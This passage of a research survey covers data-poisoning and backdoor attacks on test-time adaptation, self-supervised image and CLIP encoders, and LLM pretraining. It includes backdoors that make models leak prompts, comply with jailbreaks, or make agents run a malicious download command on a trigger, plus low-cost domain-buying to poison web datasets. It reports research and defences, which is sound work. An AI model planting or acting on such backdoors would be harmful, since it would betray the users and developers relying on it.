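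Su and colleagues used two kinds of poison. The first makes the surrogate spread its probability evenly over all the wrong classes, which produces large updates in methods like TENT. A system can block this kind by ignoring uncertain predictions, so the second makes the surrogate confidently wrong, with a different wrong class for each true class. For both kinds, the attacker also keeps the poison's internal features close to those of ordinary images, so that it harms predictions on other people's inputs.

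The table gives the percentage of honest users' images, which were badly corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, that each method misclassified. Half of all inputs were poisoned. The researchers changed the attacks of Wu and Cong and their colleagues to fit the new rules. Without adaptation, the network misclassified 43.8% of the honest users' images.

| Method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack | Cong and colleagues' attack | Su and colleagues, confident poison | Su and colleagues, uncertain poison |
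|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7 | 26.0 | 33.8 | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| RPL | 21.0 | 21.9 | 22.4 | 52.0 | 72.4 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 23.4 | 45.2 | 29.7 |
| TTAC | 17.4 | 18.6 | 17.8 | 34.0 | 18.7 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 26.8 | 24.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 18.1 | 17.5 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 19.1 | 17.0 |

Su and colleagues conclude that these methods are more robust than people had believed. The bottom two rows support this conclusion, since CoTTA and ROID lost less than three points under any of these attacks and remained much more accurate than the frozen network. But the top two rows are evidence against it, because a more restricted attacker did far more damage to TENT and RPL than the adapted versions of the earlier attacks did. Under the strongest attack, TENT was less accurate than the frozen network.

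Results on other images were similar but less clear. On photographs in 100 categories, the uncertain poison raised SAR's error rate from 32% to 56% but raised CoTTA's by less than one percentage point. On a corrupted version of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a simpler attack raised the error rates of CoTTA and ROID by about six points each.

An attacker on a shared service would find it hard to poison half of all inputs. When 10% of inputs were poisoned, the uncertain poison still raised TENT's error rate from 20.7% to 39.2%, and at 20% the error rate reached 62.2%. SAR's error rate rose by only about one percentage point at 10%. In Kloft and Laskov's centroid detector, an attacker who supplies 10% of the inputs can move the centre by no more than about a ninth of the radius on average. Limiting the attacker's share therefore seems to protect TENT much less than it protects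 a simple average.

The noise was also strong, changing each pixel by up to 30% of its range, more than twice what Cong and colleagues allowed. Su and colleagues think people might overlook the extra noise because the pictures were already badly corrupted. People would probably notice it on clear photographs.

### Why some methods hold up better

Su and colleagues tested which features protect a method by adding them one at a time to plain entropy minimisation. With no protection, the error rate was 74% under the uncertain poison and 54% under the confident poison. Skipping inputs with uncertain predictions cut the error rate to 36% for the uncertain poison but only to 46% for the confident poison, because confident poison passes the filter. Training the model to give the same answer for altered versions of each image cut the rates to 20% and 24%, respectively. Adding a slowly changing average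 of the model's past weights to guide the updates brought both to about 20%, close to the error rate without an attack.

Those results depend on the attacker not planning for the defence. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) found that CoTTA, which combines altered images with a slow average, held their attack to a success rate of about 13%. When they blurred, cropped or flipped the poisoned images, the rate rose to about 41%. They explain that these changes force the poison to push the model in a consistent direction, so its effect survives averaging. They did not design the noise for CoTTA, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

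### Choosing whose image to misclassify

Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker wants images that carry a chosen trigger, such as a small patch or a wavy pattern, to receive a label of the attacker's choice, while all other images get much the same labels as before. This aim is narrower than lowering accuracy for everyone. Earlier targeted attacks changed the answers for a whole class, which an operator might notice as a sudden excess of one label.

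The attacker knows the network's design and initial weights but not the adaptation method, later weights or other users' images. A trigger can still appear in those images, for example as a sticker on an object that the victim photographs.

To design the noise, the attacker repeatedly splits a private set of images at random into three groups: stand-in victims with the trigger, images that carry the noise, and untouched images. The attacker then adjusts the noise so that the stand-ins get the chosen label while predictions for the untouched images change as little as possible. These two aims conflicted in 99.9% of the steps. In one set of tests, adding them together gave a success rate of 38%, while an update rule that favoured the chosen label gave 91%.

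Across three collections of corrupted images and five adaptation methods, the models gave the attacker's label to between 67% and 97% of the triggered images, compared with fewer than 4% without an attack. The noise changed each pixel by no more than about 6% of its range. Filters that skip uncertain inputs didn't help, because the poisoned images produced more confident predictions than ordinary ones. The attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against a defence called MedBN, which replaces the batch average with a median.

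These figures are weak evidence of lasting poisoning. The attack works only when the attacker's images share a batch with the victim's, because it acts through their shared average and standard deviation. The attacker designs the noise on the initial network without simulating any lasting change to its weights. The attack therefore resembles evasion carried out through someone else's input. A provider could prevent it by batching each customer's images separately, but that would not undo a harmful change to γ or β that the next customer inherits.

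### Attacking without the right answers

Attackers who want to cause errors normally need the correct labels, but the images that other users send are unlabelled. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025) found that Wu and colleagues' attack becomes much weaker without those labels, and they developed an attack that doesn't need them.

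In a well-trained classifier, images of the same class have nearly the same features near the end of the network, so each class forms its own tight cluster. The attack relies on this regularity. The attacker groups the honest images by the network's predicted labels, so it doesn't need the correct ones, and averages the features in each group. It then chooses the noise on its own images to move honest images away from their group's average and towards the average of the whole batch, and to change their features as much as possible during the update.

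Rifat and colleagues report that the attack is roughly as effective as attacks that use labels, and in some cases gives an error rate more than four points higher on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. This weakens the argument that attackers have no measure of success when a model learns without labels, because they can use the network's own groupings.

However, the attacker has far more than query access. A malicious insider supplies the latest weights, and the calculation uses other users' images, though not their labels. Nguyen and Nguyen list the attack as grey-box without access to user data, which is hard to reconcile with this level of access. Rifat and colleagues also criticise Cong and colleagues' approach for needing poison in successive batches, and argue that frequently resetting the model would remove the threat. Resetting would also discard what the model had learned from honest inputs.

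### Poison that spreads between devices

In the experiments so far, the attacker and the victims use the same model. In *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), each device instead downloads its own copy of a common model, adapts it to its own unlabelled images and returns the changes to a server. The server averages the changes into the next common model, so poison on one device can affect other devices that never received a poisoned image.

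The attacker controls a device and sees each new version of the shared model, but not the other devices' data or updates. From past versions, the attacker estimates what the other devices will contribute next, and designs the poisoned images on a surrogate for the next version. The threat is described as a single malicious device, but five of the ten devices in the main experiments were malicious. Each of the five poisoned half of its images, so a quarter of all images were poisoned.

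With TENT and ordinary averaging, the honest devices' accuracy on corrupted photographs fell from 81.2% to 78.0% with ten categories and from 68.1% to 55.2% with 100 categories. Three other ways of combining the devices' changes made almost no difference. Full knowledge of the model helped the attacker only slightly, reducing the honest devices' accuracy in the 100-category task to 54.6% instead of 55.2%.

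CoTTA fared worse than TENT here, although it had resisted Su and colleagues' attacks. On the harder task, its accuracy on honest devices fell from 65.9% to 50.7%. Iftee and colleagues attribute this to CoTTA updating more of the network. But part of the fall must have another cause, because the honest devices' accuracy was still 4.5 points lower in the attack condition than in the clean one when devices shared nothing and malicious ones could not affect the rest. For TENT, the same gap was only 1.4 points, so most of its 13-point loss probably comes from the poison.

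Accuracy fell further with smaller batches. In the harder task, average accuracy on unpoisoned images from all ten devices was 63.5% with 200 images per batch and 47.0% with ten. Iftee and colleagues think each poisoned image has more influence in a small batch. Smaller batches also mean more rounds of sharing, 1,500 instead of 75, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The studies measure damage in different ways, so the last column of the table below is not a ranking.

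| Study | What the attacker can see or use | Share of inputs poisoned | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cong and colleagues | The adaptation method and data like the training set, but no weights or outputs | All of a run of ten images (DUA) | Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 41.8% |
| Cong and colleagues | The same | About 20% of batches (TENT) | Accuracy fell by 2.9 to 11.6 points |
| Su and colleagues | Initial weights and outputs for the attacker's own queries | 10% (TENT) | Error rate rose from 20.7% to 39.2% |
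| Su and colleagues | The same | 50% (TENT) | Error rate rose from 19.7% to 73.9% |
| Su and colleagues | The same | 50% (CoTTA) | Error rate rose from 16.5% to 18.1% |
| Rifat and colleagues | Current weights and other users' images, but no labels | A small part of each batch | About as much as attacks that use labels |
| Iftee and colleagues | Each version of the common model, and control of half the devices | 25% (TENT, 100 categories) | Honest devices' accuracy fell from 68.1% to 55.2% |
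| Nguyen and Nguyen | Initial weights, and a trigger on the victims' images | Part of the victims' batch | 67% to 97% of triggered images got the attacker's label |

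## Experiments on self-supervised image and image-text training

Unlike the classifiers in the test-time experiments, an encoder can learn without labels from the start. A developer trains the encoder on many images collected from the web, then releases it for others to build on. An attacker can publish images and wait for the developer to collect them.

The attackers in these experiments poison the data before training and never query the encoder. The results are therefore direct evidence about whether label-free training can be poisoned, but only indirect evidence about poisoning by repeated queries.

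### Matching two views of an image

Most of the attacks target contrastive learning, which matches altered versions, or views, of the same image. Liu, Jia and Gong (2022), in *PoisonedEncoder*, set out the loss for SimCLR, a widely used version. At each step, SimCLR takes a batch of images and makes two views of each. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the network's outputs for two views of the same image, the loss for that pair is

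−log [ exp(sim(uᵢ, uⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(uᵢ, uₖ)/τ) ]

The sum covers every view in the batch except uᵢ. The function sim is cosine similarity, which the face-template defence also uses to compare directions. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

Suppose a batch contains one photograph of a dog and one of a car, and τ is 0.5. One dog view has a similarity of 0.8 to the other dog view and 0.2 to each car view, so its loss is about 0.47. If training raises the similarity between the dog views to 0.9 and lowers the similarity to each car view to 0, the loss falls to about 0.29. Training therefore pulls views of the same image together and pushes different images apart. Some related methods, such as BYOL and SimSiam, only pull views of the same image together.

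The most important alteration is random cropping, which cuts out part of the picture and enlarges it. Several of the attacks depend on it.

### How a trigger joins a class without labels

Suppose an attacker publishes hundreds of photographs of Rottweilers, each with the same small coloured square pasted on. The dog may look different in two views of one photograph, but the square hardly changes, so the encoder can easily lower its loss by using the square to match the views. Since the square appears only with Rottweilers, the encoder also learns to represent it much like the dogs.

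Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified model, in which the representation of a poisoned image is a mixture of the representations of the original image x and the trigger r:

f(poisoned image) = (1 − α) f(x) + α f(r)

Here α is the weight of the trigger. If x′ and r′ are the image and trigger as they appear in the second view, multiplying the two views' representations gives

(1 − α)² f(x)·f(x′) + α² f(r)·f(r′) + α(1 − α) [f(x)·f(r′) + f(r)·f(x′)]

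The encoder can increase the total by matching the dog with itself, the square with itself, or the square with the dog. Suppose α is 0.5, the dog's two views have a product of 0.8, and the square's two views have a product of 1. If the square and the dog are unrelated, the total is 0.45. If the encoder moves them closer, so that each product in the last term is 0.6, the total rises to 0.75. The incentive is weaker in practice because cosine similarity rescales every representation to the same length, so the similarity rises only from 0.90 to about 0.94.

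Labels are used only later, when someone trains a small classifier on the encoder's representations of clean, labelled photographs. The classifier learns which representations correspond to "Rottweiler", and the encoder now gives a similar representation to a car with the coloured square. The attacker has not supplied or changed any labels, but has used their own knowledge of the classes to decide which photographs should carry the square.

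### Backdoors in image-only encoders

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, tested a similar attack on ImageNet-100, which has about 130,000 photographs in 100 classes. They pasted the square on half the images of one class, about 650 images or 0.5% of the dataset. The attacker needs no information about the network or its training.

They then added the square to all 5,000 test images and counted how many from other classes the classifier assigned to the target class. Averaged over ten target classes, the count rose from 23 to 461 (a success rate of about 9%) for an encoder trained with the contrastive method MoCo v2, from 15 to 1,442 (about 29%) for BYOL, and from 13 to 830 (about 17%) for MSF. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall, so the usual tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

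The attack's success varied widely between target classes, which the averages don't show. With BYOL, it produced 3,682 false positives when the target class was gas masks but only 289 when it was vacuum cleaners. The attack also had little effect when too few images were poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, or about 65 images, MoCo v2 produced hardly more false positives than a clean encoder.

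When Saha and colleagues put the square on random images from all classes, the attack was much less effective, although they poisoned 5% of the data. Accuracy on images with the square was 42%, compared with 47% for a clean encoder. This fits the explanation above, because a square that appears on images of every class isn't associated with any particular one.

Cropping can cut off a square trigger, so Li and colleagues designed CTRL, an attack whose trigger covers the whole image. The trigger slightly strengthens certain repeating colour patterns, a change people can't easily see. The attacker has a small set of images from the target class and again knows nothing about the encoder. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded on 62% to 85% of triggered images on CIFAR-10, depending on the training method, and on 42% to 84% on the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.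 On ImageNet-100 it succeeded on only 20% to 39%.

Li and colleagues' headline success rate of 99% on CIFAR-10 requires a trigger five times as strong at test time as in the poisoned training images. When the strengths were equal, the success rate was 36%. As the trigger became stronger in both places, success rose to 100% and then fell to zero, because a very strong trigger dominates the representation and separates the image from the target class. In a supervised model, by contrast, success stayed near 100%.

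### Putting the trigger and the object in different crops

An attacker can also exploit random cropping. Liu and colleagues describe an attack that needs no trigger and makes one particular photograph, such as a certain stop sign, more likely to be labeled as a class the attacker chooses, such as speed-limit signs. The attacker places the photograph next to one of a speed-limit sign and publishes the combined picture. One random crop may contain mainly the stop sign and another mainly the speed-limit sign. The encoder treats the two crops as views of one image and learns to represent them alike.

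In Liu and colleagues' attack, the attacker has 50 images of the desired class but does not know the training data, the network or the loss. They poisoned 1% of the data, or 500 images in CIFAR-10 and 1,000 in Tiny-ImageNet. The attack succeeded in 40% to 100% of trials, depending on the training data and the later classification task. These rates are rough because each comes from ten trials. When the training data was the full ImageNet collection of more than a million images, the attack succeeded in 70% of trials on one task.

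Liu and colleagues also adapted an attack designed for supervised learning. It succeeded in at most 10% of trials, even though they gave the attacker a clean encoder and the loss function. Someone who had tried only this attack might have concluded that contrastive learning resists poisoning.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, used the same idea to plant a backdoor. Their attack, CorruptEncoder, pastes an object from the target class and a trigger into an unrelated background. It needs only three pictures of the object. The attacker chooses the layout to maximise the probability p that one crop shows only the object and the other shows the trigger without the object:

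p = (1/S) ∫ p₁(s) p₂(s) ds

The crop size s ranges from 0 to S. Here p₁ is the probability that a crop lies entirely within the object, and p₂ is the probability that it contains the whole trigger but none of the object. The best layout puts the object at one end of a background about twice its width, with the trigger in the middle of the remaining space.

With 650 poisoned images, or 0.5% of ImageNet-100, CorruptEncoder succeeded on 72% to 96% of triggered images across four classification tasks. In the same setting, Saha and colleagues' attack succeeded on 1% to 14%, CTRL on 18% to 35%, and a version of PoisonedEncoder on 44% to 77%. CorruptEncoder also worked with different networks and training methods.

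These results seem to conflict with a test by Saha and colleagues. When the square appeared in only one of the two views, false positives averaged 52 instead of 461, so they concluded that the attack doesn't depend on a difference between the views. But both views in that test came from the same photograph of the target object, so the encoder could match them by the object and give the square little weight. In a successful CorruptEncoder pair, the view with the trigger doesn't contain the object, so the encoder can match the views only by representing the trigger and the object alike.

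A triggered photograph may still contain a panda, say, which pulls its representation away from the target class. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, try to remove this pull. They split the representation into a part of length a that points towards the target class and a remainder of length b at right angles to it. The cosine similarity to the target class is then

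a / √(a² + b²)

If a is 0.3 and b is 0.9, the similarity is 0.32. Doubling a raises it to 0.55, but reducing b to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The attacker therefore puts the trigger on many unrelated pictures and places each beside a picture from the target class, so that the encoder learns to give little weight to whatever else appears with the trigger. Chen and colleagues used at most 0.5% poison and no knowledge of the network, and improved on earlier attacks' success rates by 1.2% to 45.9% on ImageNet-100.

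### Captions as loose labels

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, uses contrastive learning on captioned images to train an image encoder and a text encoder. The encoders learn to give an image and its own caption similar representations, and to separate mismatched pairs. A user can then classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat".

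Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, poisoned an image-text model by adding images with false captions to its training data. To make CLIP classify a particular photograph as a basketball, the attacker adds several copies of it, each with a different caption about basketball. If the captions were all the same, the model could fit the false pairs by changing its representation of the text instead of the image.

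Three false image-caption pairs among 3 million caused the error the attacker chose in 40% of the models trained. For a backdoor, the attacker put a small patch on 300 different images and gave them captions for the target class. These images made up 0.01% of the data, and the backdoor succeeded about half the time. The attacker must be able to add pairs to the training data and know suitable captions, but does not use the model's weights or outputs.

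These poison rates are much lower than those for image-only encoders, but they are weaker evidence about learning without labels, because a false caption works almost like a false label. Carlini and Terzis say that their method directly follows attacks on supervised classifiers. Most captions in such datasets come from ordinary web pages, and nobody wrote them as training labels, but the model still learns from them which images belong with which words. An attacker who poisons an image-only encoder has no such direct way to connect an image with a class.

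The poison rates also make the difference in effort look larger than it was. Carlini and Terzis's backdoor used 300 images and CorruptEncoder used 650, but Carlini and Terzis's image-text dataset was more than 20 times as large. They found that 300 poisoned images worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million. With 75, the backdoor weakened once the dataset reached about 2 million. For these models, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the dataset, at least once there are enough of them. Larger networks were also easier to backdoor.

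An attacker may be able to replace an image but not its caption. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested this on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million image-caption pairs, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). They found captions that mentioned the target class and replaced their images. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, caused the chosen misclassification in 60% of cases. In a separate test, replacing the same number made an image filter wrongly classify a chosen image as unsafe in over 90% of cases. The results come from a single trained model, and the attacker still relies on captions, though other people wrote them.

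| Attack | What the attacker has | Poison | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | Hundreds of images of the target class | 650 images (0.5%) | About 9% to 29% |
| Li and colleagues (CTRL) | A small set of images of the target class | 1% | 62% to 85% on CIFAR-10, 20% to 39% on ImageNet-100 |
| Liu and colleagues (PoisonedEncoder) | The target image and 50 images of the desired class | 500 or 1,000 images (1%) | 40% to 100% |
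| Zhang and colleagues (CorruptEncoder) | Three images of the target class and unrelated backgrounds | 650 images (0.5%) | 72% to 96% |
| Carlini and Terzis, one chosen image | The image and suitable captions | 3 pairs (0.0001%) | 40% |
| Carlini and Terzis, backdoor | Assorted images and suitable captions | 300 pairs (0.01%) | About 50% |
| Carlini and colleagues | Control of images with existing captions | 1,000 images (0.00025%) | 60%, or over 90% against the filter |

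### Getting poison into a web-scraped dataset

Most of these experiments assume that the developer will collect the attacker's images. Carlini and colleagues found a way to make this almost certain. Datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the websites have since closed, and their domain names are for sale. Anyone who buys one can replace the original images with their own for every developer who downloads them afterwards.

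At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 a year. That is about 40,000 images, 40 times as many as in the test above, although only those with suitable captions would be useful for attacking CLIP. To find out whether people still downloaded the lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they served no images.

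They also looked for signs that someone had already used the method by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. The one suspicious domain in a dataset called CC3M belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found no suspicious domains in LAION-400M.

For image-only training, captions would not limit the attacker's choice of images, but the image-only experiments do not settle whether the attacker could buy control of enough of them. On LAION-400M, $1,000 bought control of about 0.05% of the images, the rate at which Saha and colleagues' attack had almost no effect. But 0.05% was only about 65 images in their experiment, and would be about 200,000 in LAION-400M. If the number of poisoned images matters more than their share, as it did for CLIP, 200,000 would be more than enough.

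An attacker could submit some of the same poisoned data as queries instead of placing it on purchased domains. If a photo-search service trained its next encoder on pictures that users upload, an attacker could upload the 650 CorruptEncoder images without labeling them or seeing any results. None of these studies tested an encoder trained on its users' queries. The service might notice hundreds of uploads with the same trigger, though they might be too small a share of its data to stand out.

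Dataset maintainers can prevent the domain attack by publishing a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of each image so that developers can discard any download that doesn't match. Maintainers of six datasets adopted this after Carlini and colleagues warned them. But the check also discards a lot of harmless data, because websites often resize or recompress images. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Hashes also can't help if an image was already poisoned when the maintainer recorded its hash.

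### What the defences cost

Developers can also try to weaken the poison during training or remove its effects afterwards. The table shows results for defences that worked. Saha and colleagues measured success by the number of false positives.

| Defence | Study | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the encoder using 25% of the data, all clean | Saha and colleagues | 1,683 to 38 | 50% to 45% |
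| The same, using 5% | Saha and colleagues | 1,683 to 54 | 50% to 32% |
| Taking both crops from nearby areas | Zhang and colleagues | 90% to 1% | 61% to 56% |
| Training without random crops | Zhang and colleagues | 90% to 2% | 61% to 31% |
| Voting among 100 separately trained encoders | Liu and colleagues | 80% to 0% | About 71% to 43% |

In the copying defence, the developer trains a new encoder to reproduce the old one's similarities between images, using only clean images. Because these images don't contain the trigger, the new encoder doesn't learn how the old one responded to it. The defence with nearby crops works because the trigger and the object usually appear in both views or in neither. It lowers accuracy by about five percentage points, much less than giving up random cropping altogether does.

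Liu and colleagues avoided the loss of accuracy by training the poisoned encoder further on clean images. This reduced the attack's success, but the developer needs a large collection of checked images.

Filtering the data is less demanding but easier to evade. PoisonedEncoder repeats the same target image many times, so Liu and colleagues looked for unusually tight clusters of similar pictures. This method caught the basic attack but missed nearly all the poison when the attacker cropped the pictures slightly before combining them. SCAn, a detector that looks for unusual patterns in representations, caught only 28% of CTRL's triggered images when it wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean ones. It caught 63% when the same trigger was used in a supervised model. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to contrastive learning, which mixes the triggered images with genuine members of the target class.

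*BackdoorIDS* (2026) objects that several earlier defences need the encoder's training data, which a user who downloads a trained encoder may not have. It proposes a detector that examines images when they reach the encoder and needs no extra data or training. The detector outperformed earlier methods on several kinds of encoder, including CLIP. *CleanCLIP* (2023) instead trains the image and text encoders of an image-text model separately on clean data, to break the link between a trigger and its false captions.

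### Newer encoders and masked images

The older attacks remain relevant, although some of their success rates are out of date. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) still tests a new defence against CTRL at 0.5% poison. Chen and colleagues' improvements suggest that the early image-only attacks had low success rates partly because their poisons were poorly designed, and not because of a lasting strength of label-free training. Newer work on defending self-supervised encoders includes *The Platonic Defense* (2026) and *DEFUSE* (2026).

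It is less certain how well the attacks would work against the largest current encoders. Saha, Li, Liu, Zhang and their colleagues mostly used ResNet-18, a small network, and datasets of 50,000 to 130,000 images. Developers now also use models to select training images. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes selection with CLIP and DINOv2, a self-supervised image encoder, and treats poisoning as a serious threat to the resulting models. Selection might remove crude composite images like PoisonedEncoder's, but it might miss CTRL's, which look almost the same as ordinary images.

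Recent attacks on image-text models are often less informative about label-free learning than their titles suggest. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) poisons CLIP's training through the text, which confirms that captions are useful to an attacker. The attack in *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) requires control of the whole training process, which is far more than adding data. *DPOison-VL* (2026) attacks Qwen3-VL-2B, a current model that answers questions about images, with poison rates of 1% to 8%. But it poisons preference data, which marks the better of two answers and so works as a kind of label.

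Methods that don't match two views of an image show the clearest signs of resistance. Saha and colleagues tested two older ones, which train a network to solve jigsaw puzzles made from an image or to tell how far the image has been rotated. The attack had little effect on either, but both produced poor encoders, with about 20% accuracy compared with 50% to 60% for the contrastive methods.

Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, are a more serious alternative. They were about 64% accurate in the same experiments, and the attack raised their false positives only from 13 to 82 out of 5,000 test images. Saha and colleagues suggest that this may be because the method doesn't train the network to represent different views of an image similarly. However, they also retrained the whole masked network on clean labelled images, which may have removed part of the backdoor.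 For the other methods, they left the encoder unchanged and trained only a classifier on top. They had also designed the attack for methods that match views. A later paper, *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022), studies attacks on masked-image training.

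## Experiments on language models trained on unlabelled text

Developers of large language models also start with data from the web. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict each token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. If the model gives the actual next token a probability p, its loss is

−log p

The loss is 0.69 when the model gives the actual token a probability of 50%, and 4.6 when it gives it 1%. Training changes the model's weights to lower the average loss over billions of tokens. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1% would have a perplexity of 100.

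Next-token prediction is self-supervised because the targets come from the text itself. Some people would not call it unsupervised, because each prediction has the form of a classification, with the next token as the correct class, and because people wrote the text, including many questions followed by answers. An attacker who writes a document chooses both a passage and its continuation, which is much like choosing an input and its label. But nobody labels the documents for training, so the attacker doesn't have to get past a labeller.

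### What the poison has to survive

After pretraining, a model can continue text but is poor at following instructions, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers, many of them written by people. In preference training, it learns from judgements about which answers are better, often through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers with the better one marked. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Developers usually choose the data for these later stages much more carefully than web text, so an attacker who poisons the pretraining data needs an effect that later training on clean, labelled data doesn't remove.

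Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested this on models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, and then applied clean fine-tuning and DPO. The attacker can add documents but knows nothing about the model or its later training. The poison imitated conversations with an assistant, and Zhang and colleagues tried four goals in separate models:

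- Denial of service, in which the model produces gibberish when a trigger appears.
- Context extraction, in which a trigger makes the model repeat its prompt, which may be confidential.
- Jailbreaking, in which a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests.
- Belief manipulation, in which the model favours a chosen product or a false fact for every user, without a trigger.

All the attacks except jailbreaking survived. Models poisoned for denial of service produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and behaved normally without it. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a handcrafted attack. The jailbreaking trigger did not make models measurably less safe, but it often made their replies incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour, so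 a more capable model might be less resistant.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the denial-of-service attack still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. They consider it practical for an attacker to poison even 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before developers copy it. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, the open model that Zhang and colleagues imitated, so such an attacker could control about 0.27% of the training data.

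### A number of documents instead of a share

Poisoning 0.001% of a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would take 100 million poisoned tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poison as the dataset grows. They trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models, covering all four sizes, on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half, all of the two smaller sizes, were trained on 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

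The attack was again meant to make the model output gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues counted it as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, and the successful attacks raised it by more than 200. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, although they made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents, it did not work reliably at any size.

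They found the same pattern for a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. For this test, they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Carlini and Terzis's experiments on captioned images had given similar results. A likely reason is that training on clean data without the trigger does little to weaken a backdoor. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned examples.

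The result is narrow, however. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than leading systems. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic later training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any document into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

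The share still matters for an availability attack, which tries to make a model worse for everyone. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned and clean models on ordinary text and found that the relative rise in perplexity was approximately

C εᵃ

where ε is the poison rate, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If the attacker adds a fixed number of documents and the developer collects ten times as much text, ε falls to a tenth and the damage falls by a factor of 10ᵃ. Clean text does counteract this kind of poison, because both affect the same predictions.

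Mixing clean examples into poisoned data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, all with the same unusual instruction. Under that instruction, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning. The rate rose to 16% when only 20% of the data was poisoned and the rest was clean examples without the instruction. Clarke and colleagues think the clean examples teach the model to associate the bad behaviour with the instruction rather than the task. The experiments used small, fine-tuned models, so the size of any such effect in pretraining is an open question.

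### Making an agent run a command

Later work has tested a more harmful behaviour and a complete training process. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The attacker wants the agent to download and run a malicious program when a trigger appears. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion pretraining tokens, then used clean data for fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

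One trigger tested was a rare string of characters that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which an employee of that company might type without the attacker's involvement. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

| Parameters | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
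|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 tries makes the figures look high. An agent with an 8% chance of producing the command on each try, for every prompt, would score about 93% on this measure. Hu and colleagues argue that the measure is appropriate because an agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean agents on ordinary tasks.

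The form of the poison strongly affected the results. The figures in the table are for poison documents written in the style of technical documentation, which state the link between trigger and command as a fact. When the poison instead showed sample conversations, the largest agent's score for ordinary file paths was 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily replaces a learned way of replying but doesn't correct a false belief about what a situation requires.

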